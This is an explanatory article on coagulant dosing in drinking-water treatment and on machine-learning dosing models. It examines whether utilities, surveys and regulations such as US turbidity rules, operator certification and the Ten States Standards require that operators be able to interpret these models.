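# Interpretability and Operator Trust in Machine-Learning Control of Drinking-Water Treatment

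## How does a plant decide how much coagulant to add, and what would a model change?

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from its inputs to its output. In drinking-water treatment, it comes up mostly in deciding how much coagulant to add to the raw water. Coagulants, usually aluminium or iron salts, make fine particles clump together so that they settle or a filter catches them. The right dose changes with the weather, the season and the source. Operators, who run the plant shift by shift, choose the dose using bench tests, instruments, written tables and experience. Since the 1990s, researchers have trained models on plant records to predict the dose, and at some plants software now adjusts it automatically. Many engineers think operators must understand a recommendation before they act on it. Whether they are right, or whether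 a well-tested model that nobody can follow could work as well, depends a good deal on what the dose does and why it is hard to get right.

### From the river to the tap

A conventional plant treats surface water in five steps. The first is coagulation, in which the plant adds coagulant where the water is mixed violently, because the reaction is over in a fraction of a second. The second is flocculation, in which slow paddles keep the particles colliding so that they form loose clumps called flocs. *Treatment processes, coagulation*, by New Zealand's water regulator, Taumata Arowai, gives 10 to 30 minutes as a common duration for this step. The paddles must turn fast enough to form many flocs without tearing them apart. The water then slows down in a settling tank, or clarifier, where the flocs sink, and passes through a filter, usually a bed of sand or similar grains. The last step is disinfection,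 which depends on the earlier steps because particles can shield microbes from the disinfectant.

Plants track all this mainly through turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, which they measure in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). A clarifier that is working properly should deliver water at 2 NTU or less, and a good filter brings that below 0.1 NTU. Neither can do much to clear badly coagulated water. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidance Manual for Compliance with the Surface Water Treatment Rules* (2020) attributes small, loose floc in the settling tank to poor mixing, a wrong dose or poor flocculation.

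### What the coagulant does

Most fine matter in river water carries a negative surface charge, so the particles repel each other and don't clump. They are also so small that they barely sink. Settling speed grows with the square of the diameter (Au, Alpert and Pernitsky, 2011, *Particle and Natural Organic Matter Removal in Drinking Water*), so a particle one micrometre across falls ten thousand times more slowly than a clump of the same density a tenth of a millimetre across.

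Coagulants get around this repulsion in two ways. In charge neutralisation, positively charged metal species stick to the particles and cancel their charge, so the particles can stick together. In sweep flocculation, the plant adds far more metal than is needed to neutralise the charge, and the surplus forms a jelly-like metal hydroxide that traps particles as it settles. Which mechanism dominates depends on pH, dose and the type of coagulant. Irish training slides for plant operators, from LASNTG (2024), favour charge neutralisation with a controlled dose and pH, because it uses less chemical and leaves less sludge. It also requires more precise dosing, because a moderate overdose can give the particles a positive charge and make them repel each other again.

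The reaction also uses up something in the water. For ferric chloride, an iron coagulant, it runs roughly as follows:

FeCl₃ + 3 HCO₃⁻ → Fe(OH)₃ + 3 Cl⁻ + 3 CO₂

The bicarbonate on the left makes up most of a natural water's alkalinity, its capacity to absorb acid. Alum (aluminium sulphate) behaves in the same way, with each milligram consuming half a milligram of alkalinity, counted as calcium carbonate. Taumata Arowai puts usual alum doses at about 15 to 50 mg/L and notes that many New Zealand surface waters hold less than 20 mg/L of alkalinity. A dose of 40 mg/L would use up all of it, and no more floc would then form unless the plant also added lime, soda ash or another alkali. Alkalinity commonly runs out this way after heavy rain, and a plant that loses control of the problem can send turbid water and dissolved aluminium into the pipes. A model that raised the dose with turbidity but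 took no account of alkalinity could cause this failure.

### What the right dose depends on

Turbidity is often a poor guide to the coagulant dose. Natural organic matter, the dissolved residue of decaying plants that tints some waters brown, carries 10 to 100 times as much charge per unit of mass as mineral particles do. Au and colleagues compare two waters. One contains 10 mg/L of clay with 0.5 microequivalents of negative charge per milligram, so neutralising it takes 5 microequivalents of positive charge per litre. The other contains only 3 mg/L of dissolved organic carbon, but this has 10 microequivalents of negative charge per milligram, so neutralising it takes 30. The second water may look clear and still need six times as much positive charge. Organic matter therefore determines the dose for many surface waters. Turbidity meters do not measure it, so plants estimate it from how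 strongly the water absorbs ultraviolet light.

Each metal coagulant forms good floc only within a certain pH range, usually 5.5 to 7.5 for alum and somewhere within 5 to 8.5 for iron salts. Outside that range, even the right dose may produce almost no floc. Metal coagulants also work less well in cold water, and flocs sink more slowly because the water is more viscous. With aluminium, the best pH also shifts by about 0.4 units between 2 and 20 °C.

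Too little coagulant leaves turbidity, colour and microorganisms in the water, while too much wastes money, makes more sludge and can leave aluminium in the water that reaches customers. The Irish EPA's *Advice Note No. 15* (2014) attributed most breaches of the country's aluminium standard to poor control of coagulation. It treated the breaches as a sign that more serious contaminants might be getting through, rather than as a health concern in themselves. Underdosing is therefore the more serious error, and an operator who is unsure has good reason to choose a higher dose.

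### How plants set the dose today

The reference method is the jar test. The operator fills a row of jars with raw water, adds a different dose to each, stirs them fast and then slowly to imitate the plant, and lets them stand. The operator then notes which jar formed floc first, which had the largest and fastest-sinking floc, and which ended with the clearest water and the least leftover coagulant. Normally one jar is best on every measure. In difficult waters, the best dose for colour differs from the best dose for turbidity, and the operator has to look for a compromise, often by testing a second round of jars at different pH values. The test can also be misleading for plants that float their floc to the surface on fine air bubbles, because the dose that settles best in a jar may not be the dose the plant needs.

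Between jar tests, operators rely on memory and on charts or tables that give a dose for each level of turbidity or colour. With flow-paced dosing, the pump adjusts coagulant delivery in proportion to the water entering the plant. At a dose of 30 mg/L, a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour needs 30 kg of coagulant an hour, and twice that flow needs 60 kg. This keeps the dose constant as flow changes but does not determine whether the dose is right.

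Feed-forward control automates the chart. Instruments measure the raw water and an equation turns the readings into a dose. The Irish EPA works through an example with seven simulated jar tests and an ordinary spreadsheet, and arrives at this:

dose (mg/L) = 0.50 + 0.05 × colour + 0.01 × turbidity

Anyone on shift can read the equation. Twenty more degrees of colour add 1 mg/L to the dose, while twenty more units of turbidity add only 0.2 mg/L. Even without turbidity, the equation accounts for 99% of the variation in dose. Its weakness is also easy to see, because the seven samples had turbidities between 5 and 15, so its dose for a river at 150 is a guess. The agency advises examining a wider set of data before relying on the simplified version.

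Feedback control measures the result of treatment and corrects the dose. A plant can measure the turbidity of settled or filtered water, or it can use a streaming-current monitor, which estimates the charge left on the particles in a sample taken two to five minutes after dosing. The controller adjusts the dose to hold that charge at a target that staff have set with the help of jar tests. Taumata Arowai describes these monitors as very common in New Zealand and feed-forward systems as less so. Streaming-current monitors respond quickly and suit water that changes gradually. But the reading also changes with pH and dissolved salts, and the Irish guidance lists as one drawback that operators do not always see how it relates to water quality. Plants were therefore using an instrument that could be hard to interpret well before they were offered neural networks.

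### A storm, hour by hour

All of these methods work tolerably when the source water changes slowly, but rivers often change quickly. *Enhancing source water quality predictions to improve treatment by integrating watershed data* (Ortiz-Lopez, Bouchard and Rodriguez, 2026) examined hourly records from three water intakes on the Chaudière River in Quebec between April and October 2017. Average turbidity was between 7 and 15 NTU, but the peaks reached 100, 152 and 225 NTU.

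A plant on such a river might have half an hour of flocculation and a settling tank four metres deep. Water typically moves through a conventional clarifier at about 2 metres an hour, so it would spend about two hours in the tank. In this example, the river's turbidity is 10 NTU and the coagulant dose is right for it.

Some hours after rain falls upstream, turbidity at the intake starts to climb (hour 0). By hour 1 it has reached 40 NTU, and the operator, who has seen the trend on the control-room screen, draws a sample and starts a jar test. The test is finished at hour 2 and shows the right dose for water at 40 NTU, but the river is now at 90 NTU. The operator raises the dose, perhaps adding extra to allow for the trend. All the water that entered the plant during the past two hours has received too little coagulant.

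That water begins to leave the settling tank at hour 2.5, and settled turbidity rises, but the reading reflects a dose the operator has already replaced. Water with the new dose will not arrive there until hour 4.5, so the readings get worse for two hours even if the correction was right. An automatic controller working only from settled turbidity would do worse. It would first react at hour 2.5, and the effect of that change would not reach the end of the settling tank until hour 5. In the meantime it would keep raising the dose. Once the excess showed, it would cut back, and the same delay would make it cut too far. Engineers call this repeated overcorrection hunting. The Irish EPA reports that experience with automatic correction of this kind has been poor and that staff usually make the correction by hand. Turbidity rises last at the filter outlet. By then the cause is hours old, and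 the river may already be clearing, with the dose now too high.

In real tanks, some water passes through faster than the rest, so a change arrives gradually. Delays also differ between plants. At the Canadian plant in *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), a study of live prediction from plant sensors, a change in dosing alters the pressure on the filter within 30 minutes. There are still two delays, which Ortiz-Lopez and colleagues distinguish. The first runs from when the raw water changes until the required dose is known. The second runs from then until measurements of the treated water confirm that dose. A feed-forward equation cuts the first delay to minutes but does not shorten the second. A streaming-current monitor avoids part of the second.

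### Three things a model can predict

The phrase "a dosing model" covers three different kinds of prediction, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

A model may forecast the raw water without prescribing a dose. It uses upstream turbidity, river flow and rainfall to predict turbidity at the intake some hours ahead, so that the operator in the storm above could start before hour 0. In the Chaudière study, turbidity at the upstream intakes was the most useful input, followed by river flow. At a large Dutch plant, Long (2025), in *Short-Term Water Quality Forecast in the DWTP Inlet*, found that forecasts were useful up to six hours ahead and relied mostly on the last three hours of turbidity. However, the models consistently underestimated extreme peaks, when warning matters most, and a separate model built to flag those peaks caught fewer than 16% of them.

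A second type of model predicts how turbid the settled water will be for a given raw water and coagulant dose, like a jar test in software. A program tries many doses in the model and recommends the cheapest one that meets the turbidity target. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model*, built their model from real jar tests and used it to set the mixing speed as well. In on-site evaluations, the system cut coagulant use by 33.7% and the energy for flocculation by 81.4%. A plant that already used little more coagulant than it needed would save less.

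The third type predicts the dose directly from the raw water. In *Enhancing coagulation prediction in water treatment*, Zhang, Taylor and colleagues tried both approaches on more than 3,000 samples taken over three years at a Texas plant. One set of models took the dose as an input and predicted the quality of the settled water. The other took a target for that quality as an input and predicted the dose. Many dose models have no such target and learn only which doses were used with which raw water.

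### Why past doses make an awkward teacher

Training on recorded doses adjusts a model until its output is as close as possible to the doses the plant used. Under the usual squared-error measure, the best possible model predicts the average dose that operators gave to water of that kind. Suppose a certain water needs 30 mg/L, but one shift habitually gives it 32 and a more cautious shift gives it 36. If the two shifts work equally often, a perfectly trained model recommends 34. It has learned the operators' habits, including their safety margin, and its accuracy score does not measure whether a dose of 30 would have been enough.

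Huang and colleagues criticize most of the field for building models that learn from human judgments, because operators differ from one another and many add more coagulant than needed to be sure of meeting the standard. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Coagulant Dosing in Drinking Water Treatment Plants* (2025) is a good example. It used 8,303 hourly records from a full-scale Korean plant. A regression model predicted the applied dose from five properties of the raw water and the previous day's average dose, with an average error of 7.02%. Settled-water turbidity was neither an input nor a target, so the error measures how closely the model agreed with the operators. Using the previous day's dose as an input ties the model even more closely to their habits.

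Storms make this worse: in the example above, the plant's records for hours 0 to 2 pair dirty water with a dose meant for clean water, so a model fitted to them would learn some of the operator's delay. The Irish EPA has a sensible rule that the data should come only from conditions known to have given effective coagulation. Still, imitating past doses has advantages. Those doses mostly produced acceptable water, a model applies them more consistently than a rota of operators does, and operators may have chosen the margin on purpose because underdosing is the more dangerous mistake.

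Models that predict the effect of a dose avoid this problem, but they have little data outside the usual dosing range because operators avoid bad doses. Plant records can also mislead a model about cause and effect. Heavy dosing tends to coincide with dirty river water, so a carelessly built model could infer that coagulant makes water cloudy. *GVFs in the Real World* raises the related difficulty that a program may correctly learn that more chemical lowers turbidity and still choose badly when the weather changes turbidity independently. Jar tests partly address these problems because someone deliberately tries poor doses, but the results come from a jar rather than the plant itself.

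### From neural networks to reinforcement learning

Researchers have worked on such models since at least the mid-1990s. *Real-Time Water Treatment Process Control with Artificial Neural Networks*, submitted in 1996 and published in 1999, described a feed-forward controller based on a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. It used nearly 2,000 sets of plant data and predicted doses of alum and activated carbon. In *Application of artificial neural network to control the coagulant dosing*, Yu, Kang and colleagues (2000) wrote that jar tests provide information only intermittently, which makes them of little use to an automatic controller. Papers still give this reason for using models. By 2025, Chowdhury, in *Machine Learning (ML) Applications in Water Treatment*, had counted at least 91 studies of artificial intelligence in water treatment since 1997,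 of which 41 dealt with coagulation and flocculation.

The methods have followed trends in machine learning elsewhere. Fuzzy-logic systems, which encode rules such as "if turbidity is high, dose more", appeared alongside the neural networks. Tree ensembles such as random forests and XGBoost, which combine the predictions of many small decision trees, came next. Deep networks needed more data, and *Optimizing coagulant dosage using deep learning models with large-scale data* (Kim, Hua and colleagues, 2024) used five years of minute-by-minute records. Some recent designs again build in chemical or operating knowledge. *Hybrid data and knowledge driven approach for determining coagulant dosing* (2025) pairs a deep network with a rule-based expert system, and *BATNet* (Liu, Liu and Dong, 2026) adds prior knowledge to a network of the general type used in language models.

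Reinforcement learning departs further from the older work because the program learns which actions lead to good results over time, so in principle it need not copy anyone. Álvarez Díez, Pena Rois and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning-based DSS for coagulant and disinfectant dosage selection*, used it to support human decisions. *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, from the Canadian vendor RL Core, describes a program that changes the dose setting at a town's drinking-water plant by itself, within limits that operators manage. Most of this work has been slow to move from research into plants. Liu, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Application of artificial intelligence in the management of coagulation treatment engineering system*, still list adapting models from simulation to real settings as an open problem.

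### Who acts on the output, and who can read it

The same model can carry very different risks depending on how the plant uses its output. In shadow mode, the model runs on live data and the plant records its recommendations without using them. In advisory mode, it recommends a dose and an operator accepts or rejects it. In closed-loop control, its output goes to the dosing pump without approval of each change, though staff may still set limits and take over. Plants already move through similar stages with simpler equipment. In 2014, the Irish EPA suggested watching a new streaming-current monitor for a few days while the plant stays in manual control. Even for a feed-forward equation that fits on one line, it suggested that operators apply the calculated dose by hand until they trust it, and only then switch to automatic control under supervision.

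Readability is a separate property of a model. An interpretable model is one whose own working a person can read and check, such as the colour-and-turbidity equation above, a curve, or a short set of rules. An opaque model, such as a deep network or a large tree ensemble, cannot be read this way, but a second method applied after training can give an account of its output, called a post-hoc explanation. The usual choice is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides a prediction among inputs such as turbidity and temperature. Fouchal, Merabet and colleagues did this for nine deep-learning models of an Algerian plant in *Modeling Coagulant Dosage in Water Treatment Plant Using Explainable Deep Learning*. The one-line equation shows an operator the calculation that sets the dose, whereas a SHAP chart shows the result of a separate calculation about the model. The literature often blurs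 this distinction. For example, Ortiz-Lopez and colleagues use the word "interpretable" for XGBoost with SHAP.

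## Do water utilities in fact refuse models that their operators cannot follow?

Researchers who build readable models, or add explanations to opaque ones, often justify the work with assumptions about what operators want. Al-Rashed (2026), in *Wastewater Membrane Bioreactors*, writes that operators, engineers and regulators require evidence that a model's recommendations make physical sense, and that regulated plants cannot safely use machine learning without explanations. *Machine learning in wastewater treatment* (2024) treats explainability as highly important because operators will use the models. According to *Identifying Trustworthiness Challenges in Deep Learning Models for Continental-Scale Water Quality Prediction* (2025), practitioners often distrust black-box models even when those models predict better than simple ones.

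All three works are mainly about models, and none is about drinking-water plants. The two earlier papers cite other literature for their claims about users, while Al-Rashed gives no source for the sentence on what operators require. Al-Rashed's literature search combined names for one type of wastewater plant with names of modelling and explanation methods, and left out studies without quantitative performance figures. Such a search would rarely find research on operators' opinions. The claim may still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from utilities.

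### What large American utilities answered

The most direct evidence is a survey by Rapp, Capener and Sowby (2023), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*. They started with a federal list of 493 US water systems serving at least 100,000 people each, looked for the person in charge of operations at each, and invited 366 utilities to answer about 15 questions. They received 49 valid responses from 21 states.

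Twelve of the 49 utilities (24%) had used some form of AI. Their staff had experimented with predictions, run models by hand for analysis, or connected a model to part of the water system. None had a fully integrated application in continuous use. Only four mentioned using AI in treatment, and two of those had also used it in distribution, the network of pipes that carries water to customers. Five others had used it only in distribution, and one in its reservoirs. Of the 37 that had not used AI or were unsure, 25 planned to use it within five years or thought they might. Many respondents suggested optimising chemical doses as a possible use, which is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to use models for dosing.

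Respondents most often named cost and staffing as barriers. They doubted that a project would pay for itself and did not know who would maintain it. One wrote that software and programmers cost more than trained water professionals. The next most common barrier was the quantity and quality of data. Some respondents saw no need for AI, including one who wrote that the plant's existing control system already automated every useful process they knew of. Respondents raised concerns about safety, reliability and cybersecurity less often.

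Rapp and colleagues suggest that safety may have come up less because so few utilities had adopted AI. A utility that cannot find the money or staff for a project never has to decide whether its operators would follow an opaque model. Opacity could therefore rank low in 2022 and still stop projects later.

The written comments address the question more directly. One respondent described operators as having "a conservative mindset when adopting new technology". Several thought AI could be useful for drawing on past experience but wanted to leave "critical decisions" to people. Another worried that AI might keep staff from learning their jobs well enough to cope in an emergency if the system went down. Another wrote that a water system should never be "set on automatic" and that experienced staff should always monitor and operate it.

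All four comments are about who is in control, and no commenter asks to see how a model reaches its answer. The authors infer from the comments that operators hold back from technology "they do not understand". That is a reasonable interpretation, but the same objections would apply to a controller that operators could follow completely. A manager who thinks nobody should set a water system on automatic would object to letting even the one-line colour-and-turbidity equation control a pump overnight.

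The survey's numbers are also uncertain. Only 13% of the invited utilities answered, and with 49 answers from a population of 493, the margin of error is up to about 13 percentage points either way. That margin assumes that the utilities that answered resemble those that did not, which may be wrong. Some people replied that they did not know how to answer a survey about AI, and others may have been using AI inside purchased equipment without knowing it. The invitations went to directors, managers and supervisors, who could forward them, so the answers may not represent the operators who set doses. The sample excluded small utilities. The study was also finished before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which many more people had first-hand experience of AI.

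### What newer surveys add

Later surveys reached more people but mostly covered other subjects. The largest is the annual survey by the American Water Works Association (AWWA), a water-industry professional body. Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report* says that 2,171 water and wastewater professionals answered the 2026 edition between 21 September and 31 October 2025. Participation was voluntary. AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) highlights that 56% expected at least some positive impact from generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and that 49% had no policy on the use of AI.

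AWWA's *State of the Water Industry Report* (2026) also states, as quoted by the trade news site Smart Cities Dive, that water professionals "want robust safeguards before generative AI is widely adopted". This is weak evidence that they want models operators can follow. Smart Cities Dive places the line under cyberthreats, and the report singles out cybersecurity when it summarises the risks of AI, so the safeguards are probably meant to protect against hackers. The line also concerns generative AI, such as chatbots that draft reports, rather than networks that predict an alum dose.

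Adoption figures don't show whether utilities refuse models because operators cannot follow them, either. Force, in *Overcoming Barriers to Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, cites a June 2025 white paper in which an expert put AI adoption in water treatment facilities at 10 to 15% and expected 25 to 30% by the end of that year. This is one person's estimate and does not separate dosing from other uses. Water Online's *Is The Water Sector Ready For AI?* attributes the slow pace mainly to people and processes, including workforce resistance, but workers could as easily be resisting because they fear for their jobs as because they cannot follow the models. In August 2026, WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* reported almost no AI adoption in a survey of 100 professionals, but that survey was about the upkeep of pipes and equipment.

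Two smaller studies do deal with trust. *Examining the Challenges of Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Water Supply Sector* (Almheiri, Bashir and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier surveys and interviews covering ten public utilities in the United States (six large, two medium and two small). The challenges that emerged included trust and transparency, data management, ethical concerns and the difficulty of building expert knowledge into models. The researcher based the questions on a framework for adopting AI that they had already drawn up, which partly determined which challenges could emerge.

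Almheiri and colleagues then studied a large utility in the United Arab Emirates that had not yet used AI in its water business. They gave a panel of six experts and one of the authors a list of 29 challenges from the literature and asked which mattered there. The panel chose ten, including "trust and transparency" and "responsibility and accountability". It then judged, for each pair, whether either challenge causes or worsens the other, and the researchers turned those judgements into a map of causes and effects.

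The panel judged trust to be mostly an effect of other challenges. It thought that weak data security affected trust very strongly and that poor data management affected it moderately. Trust in turn affected only accountability, which also affected trust. The researchers recommended first tackling missing skills, a shortage of ready-made products, inadequate infrastructure, and privacy and data security. If the panel was right, giving everyone a readable model would leave most of the obstacles in place. Shift operators might have judged the challenges differently, however. The experts on the panel worked in planning, research, water services and project management, and they were predicting problems with systems they had never run.

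### What people said in London

On 2 April 2025 the University of Cambridge and the Environment Agency, which regulates water quality in England's rivers and coastal waters, held a workshop on AI for academics, environmental regulators, industry and civil society. In *Diving into AI?*, Borgomeo, Holmes and colleagues (2026) draw on the workshop and the literature. They take a firmer position than any of the surveys, calling the black-box nature of many AI models a "significant bottleneck" to their wide use in regulated industries. Their reason is that these industries need clear procedures for deciding who is accountable.

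The article also lists ten factors that came up prominently at the workshop. One is uncertainty and explainability, and another is transparency, which covers ethics and individual rights. The other eight are government rules and guidance, public acceptance, sustainable computing infrastructure, leadership, money, skilled staff, data, and compatibility with existing systems, including security. Borgomeo and colleagues expect government rules and guidance to matter most, and describe data as one of the largest bottlenecks. They expect organisations to begin with lower-risk work, such as preparing water-quality reports.

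The article is mainly about the needs of regulators. Many of its authors work for the Environment Agency, one works for the Drinking Water Inspectorate, which oversees tap water, and several work for engineering and technology firms. None lists a water company as an employer. The article argues that public decisions about water should be easy to interpret, by which it means decisions such as where to send inspectors or when to warn swimmers. An official who sends an inspector to one farm and not another may have to explain the choice to the farmer. A treatment plant has a duty to deliver safe water, and its staff can often justify a dose with a jar test and the turbidity of the filtered water, even if nobody can explain the model that suggested it. The bottleneck the article describes may well exist for dosing too, but a workshop centred on environmental regulation is weak evidence for it.

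### Why an operator might want to follow the calculation

People who want understandable models give several different reasons, and not all of them call for a model that an operator can read.

One possible reason for operators' caution is personal responsibility. Rapp and colleagues link that caution to operators' role in protecting public health. The panel in the Emirates made the related point that responsibility becomes hard to assign when a system acts without human intervention. Both points have some basis in what utility staff told researchers, though mostly staff senior to control-room operators. The worry is easiest to understand in advisory mode, because an operator who cannot tell a sensible recommendation from a foolish one is still responsible for deciding whether to follow it.

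Another reason for wanting a model that operators can follow is to check its doses against known chemistry. Al-Rashed asserts this about wastewater plants, in arguing for physically meaningful recommendations, but the argument applies readily to coagulation. A model that ignores alkalinity could recommend too much alum for a river in flood. An operator who can see the omission knows to add alkali or distrust the dose. However, an operator who knows the chemistry could catch this mistake from the dose and the alkalinity reading alone. Being able to follow the model's reasoning helps more when the dose looks plausible but the reason behind it is wrong.

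An operator who can follow the model can, for example, trace a wrong dose to a faulty sensor. The Irish equation from the previous section gives a dose of 2.6 mg/L for water with a colour of 40 degrees and a turbidity of 10 NTU. If dirt on the colour meter makes it read 140, the dose jumps to 7.6 mg/L, and anyone with the equation can see that the extra 5 mg/L comes entirely from colour. The operator can then check the colour by looking at a glass of the water. With an opaque model, the operator would see only that the dose had nearly tripled. This is a strong argument, but it appears in none of the survey comments that Rapp and colleagues quote. The closest is a utility's remark that accurate field measurements are particularly important. There are also other ways to find a bad sensor, and Borgomeo and colleagues list detecting sensor faults and drift as a job for machine learning itself.

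The need to take over in an emergency is the reason with the clearest support from a utility, since a respondent raised it without prompting. This need may also be growing more pressing. The AWWA report, as quoted by Smart Cities Dive, warns that utilities are losing knowledge as experienced operators retire without enough succession planning. But a readable model solves only part of this problem, because the respondent feared that operators would lose practice, and any automation that works well can cause that. An operator who has watched a transparent controller for three years without running a jar test may know exactly how it sets the dose, yet still be slow to find the right dose by hand when it fails.

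A utility may also refuse a model it cannot explain because it might have to defend a decision to a regulator. Borgomeo and colleagues make this case from the regulators' side, and Al-Rashed refers to a regulatory expectation that automated decisions in critical infrastructure can be explained. Neither gives an example of a drinking-water plant that got into trouble because it could not explain a model. People in the industry may expect the law to require such an explanation whether or not it does.

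Several of these reasons reflect a more general fear that a model will face conditions absent from its training data. *Machine learning in wastewater treatment* describes unstable behaviour in such conditions as a common problem that developers must fix before users will regard the technology as reliable. Rapp and colleagues cite a similar warning from the engineer Tom Walski that AI models depend on the past being a good guide to the future. An operator who can follow a model may notice when conditions fall outside its training data, but so may one who only knows the range of turbidity in the training records.

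### A rule, a buyer's preference or a habit

"Utilities require interpretability" could mean that they have a written condition and reject models that fail it. Neither the surveys nor the account of the London workshop records a case of this. In late 2025 about half of AWWA's respondents had no AI policy in which such a condition could appear, although a utility could still put one in a contract. *GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities* (Chandrasekeran, 2025), a paper from the International Water Association, promotes systems that adjust pumps and chemical dosing by themselves within set limits. It is advocacy by a consultant and is weak evidence of what utilities will accept, but it would be odd for a professional association to publish it if its members had a firm rule against opaque control.

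The evidence that utilities prefer models their operators can follow is a little better, though most of it comes from sellers. *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI*, published by Xylem, a large supplier of water technology, puts transparency and explainability first among the principles for governing AI. A company is unlikely to advertise something it thinks its customers don't care about. A guest column in Water Online (2025) warns that staff without training and trust may hesitate to act on AI advice, so that good recommendations go unused. This gives utilities a commercial reason for the preference, especially if they already doubt that a project will pay for itself, because a model that operators ignore wastes money. Yet operators can come to trust equipment they do not fully understand. Many already work with streaming-current monitors, whose readings can be hard to interpret.

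The surveys best support the conclusion that water utilities tend to keep experienced people in charge of decisions that affect public health and expect new technology to prove itself first. Such a utility might well turn down an opaque controller, but it might also turn down a readable one, or accept an opaque one in advisory mode after a long trial. The surveys can't distinguish these possibilities, because none asked utilities whether they would buy a readable dosing model or an equally accurate opaque one.

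## What do laws, official guidance and plant standards require?

A law or plant standard could prohibit models that operators cannot follow, even if utilities have no such rule of their own. Some rules that affect dosing set limits for the treated water and require qualified people to run the plant, whether a person, an equation or a neural network chooses the dose. Others concern the control system, including how a utility must test it and what must happen when it fails. Neither US federal water rules nor a widely used standard for unattended plants requires a utility to explain a control algorithm, though the standard comes close. The European Union's AI Act would require more of some systems from December 2027, but many dosing models may fall outside it.

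### Limits on the water

*Enhanced Filtration and Disinfection* (1998), in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets the US turbidity limits for systems that serve at least 10,000 people. At a conventional plant, filtered water must measure 0.3 NTU or less in at least 95% of each month's readings and must never exceed 1 NTU. The eCFR's *What strengthened combined filter effluent turbidity limits must my system meet* (2002) sets the same limits for smaller systems. A plant that takes a reading every four hours has 180 in a 30-day month, so nine can be above 0.3 NTU. Two days of high turbidity after a storm could use up all nine.

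These limits are a practical check on whether treatment removes microbes. The eCFR's *Filtration and Disinfection* (1989) requires treatment that reliably removes or inactivates 99.9% of *Giardia*, a parasite, and 99.99% of viruses. A plant that filters its water is considered to achieve this if it meets the filtration and disinfection requirements, so it doesn't have to count parasites in the tap water.

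The larger systems must also measure the turbidity of the water from each filter continuously and record it every 15 minutes. If a filter exceeds 1 NTU in two consecutive readings, the utility must report it to the state and give the obvious reason or, if it cannot find one, produce a profile of the filter's performance within seven days. This is the closest the turbidity rules come to requiring an explanation, and the explanation concerns only the event at the filter. A utility could report that the coagulant dose was too low without knowing why a model had set that dose, although a state inspector might well ask why.

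The same regulations similarly allow a utility to use an unlisted filtration technology if the utility shows the state, through pilot studies or other means, that the technology consistently removes enough microbes. The provision does not cover dosing software, but it is a precedent for accepting test results as evidence that a treatment is safe.

Some rules do prescribe the treatment process. The Idaho Administrative Code requires conventional plants to add coagulant whenever they run. A plant that followed a model's recommendation to add no coagulant on a clear winter day would break this rule, even if its filtered water stayed below 0.3 NTU. The utility could prevent that by programming a minimum dose, which again does not require anyone to understand the model.

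Other countries also assess plants by the quality of their water. Health Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* call for continuous monitoring of each filter, partly because a rapid rise in turbidity can mean that the process has failed and health is at risk. Ireland's aluminium standard applies to the treated water regardless of how the plant chose its dose. All such limits reveal a bad dose hours late, as in the storm described earlier. Someone has to notice the problem sooner, which is one reason the law also regulates who runs the plant.

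### A certified person in charge

US federal law requires plants that treat surface water to have qualified operators who meet state requirements. The EPA's *Operator Certification Guidelines* (2000) set out what states must demand. Anyone who makes "process control/system integrity decisions" that affect public health must hold a certificate. Each system must also name at least one operator in "responsible charge", with authority over decisions about water quality and quantity. A certified operator must be available on every shift. The EPA withholds 20% of a state's federal grant for drinking-water loans if the state has no certification programme.

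The EPA declined to list which decisions count as process control decisions and left that to the states, but choosing a coagulant dose appears to be one. Advisory mode fits the guidelines easily because a certified operator still makes the decision. The guidelines do not discuss closed-loop control.

The closest parallel is how they treat standard operating procedures. Where a state lets a plant rely on written procedures, a certified operator trained in them must still make the process control decisions, and a suitably senior operator should be reachable. By analogy, the certified operator who sets the controller's limits and can switch it off would be responsible for the doses it delivers, though a state could decide otherwise. The same question of responsibility arises when the controller uses a simple equation, so the answer should not depend on whether anyone can interpret the model.

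Certification also gives operators' concern about personal responsibility some legal basis. The EPA requires states to be able to revoke an operator's certificate, and to suspend it or take other action for misconduct. It is unclear whether following a model's bad recommendation would ever count as misconduct. Operators whose livelihoods depend on a certificate still have a reason to check the dose, even though no rule requires them to understand how the model calculated it.

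### Plants that run with nobody on site

The rules most relevant to automatic control deal with plants that run unattended. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board, which represents ten US states and Ontario, includes a policy statement on such plants in its *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), usually called the Ten States Standards. The standards are a guide for the authorities that review plant designs, as the Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* explains, and states adapt them to their own laws. Many states outside the board also use them in their design requirements. The current edition dates from 2022, so a utility planning unattended operation now would need to check its wording and the state's own rules.

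In the 2012 edition, the board encourages automation that helps operators but sets demanding conditions for leaving a surface-water plant unattended. The utility must start with an engineering report that identifies every critical feature the control system will monitor or operate and describes the conditions that would shut the plant down. It must also give the reviewing authority a plan for a demonstration period of at least six months, with a certified operator on duty throughout. During that period, staff must run challenge tests on each critical component, for example by simulating a fault. The final plan must address every problem and alarm that occurred.

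A major alarm must shut the plant down automatically, and the plant must not restart itself. The control system must be able to respond to a minor alarm and adjust. The utility must store enough treated water to supply customers while the plant is off. Staff must be able to run all equipment by hand. A certified operator must always be on standby, close enough to reach the plant within a reasonable time and able to control it remotely. A certified person must visit every day, and staff must check the communication and control systems every week.

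Stopping a plant can be dangerous. Under federal rules in the eCFR, a plant that disinfects surface water without filtering it must have either backup equipment or an automatic shut-off that stops water delivery when the water contains too little disinfectant. If the state finds that a shut-off would create an unreasonable health risk or interfere with fire protection, the plant must have the backup equipment.

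An opaque controller could meet nearly all of the board's conditions, since they concern what the system does and who can step in. The exception may be the operations manual, which must give operators "step by step procedures for understanding and using the automated control system". A manual for a neural network could list its inputs, its permitted range of doses, the meaning of each alarm and how to take over, but it could not explain why the network chose 34 mg/L instead of 30. A reviewer would accept such a manual if they took "understanding" to mean knowing how to operate the system, but not if they took it to mean following the network's calculation. The first reading is more likely, given the emphasis on procedures and emergencies.

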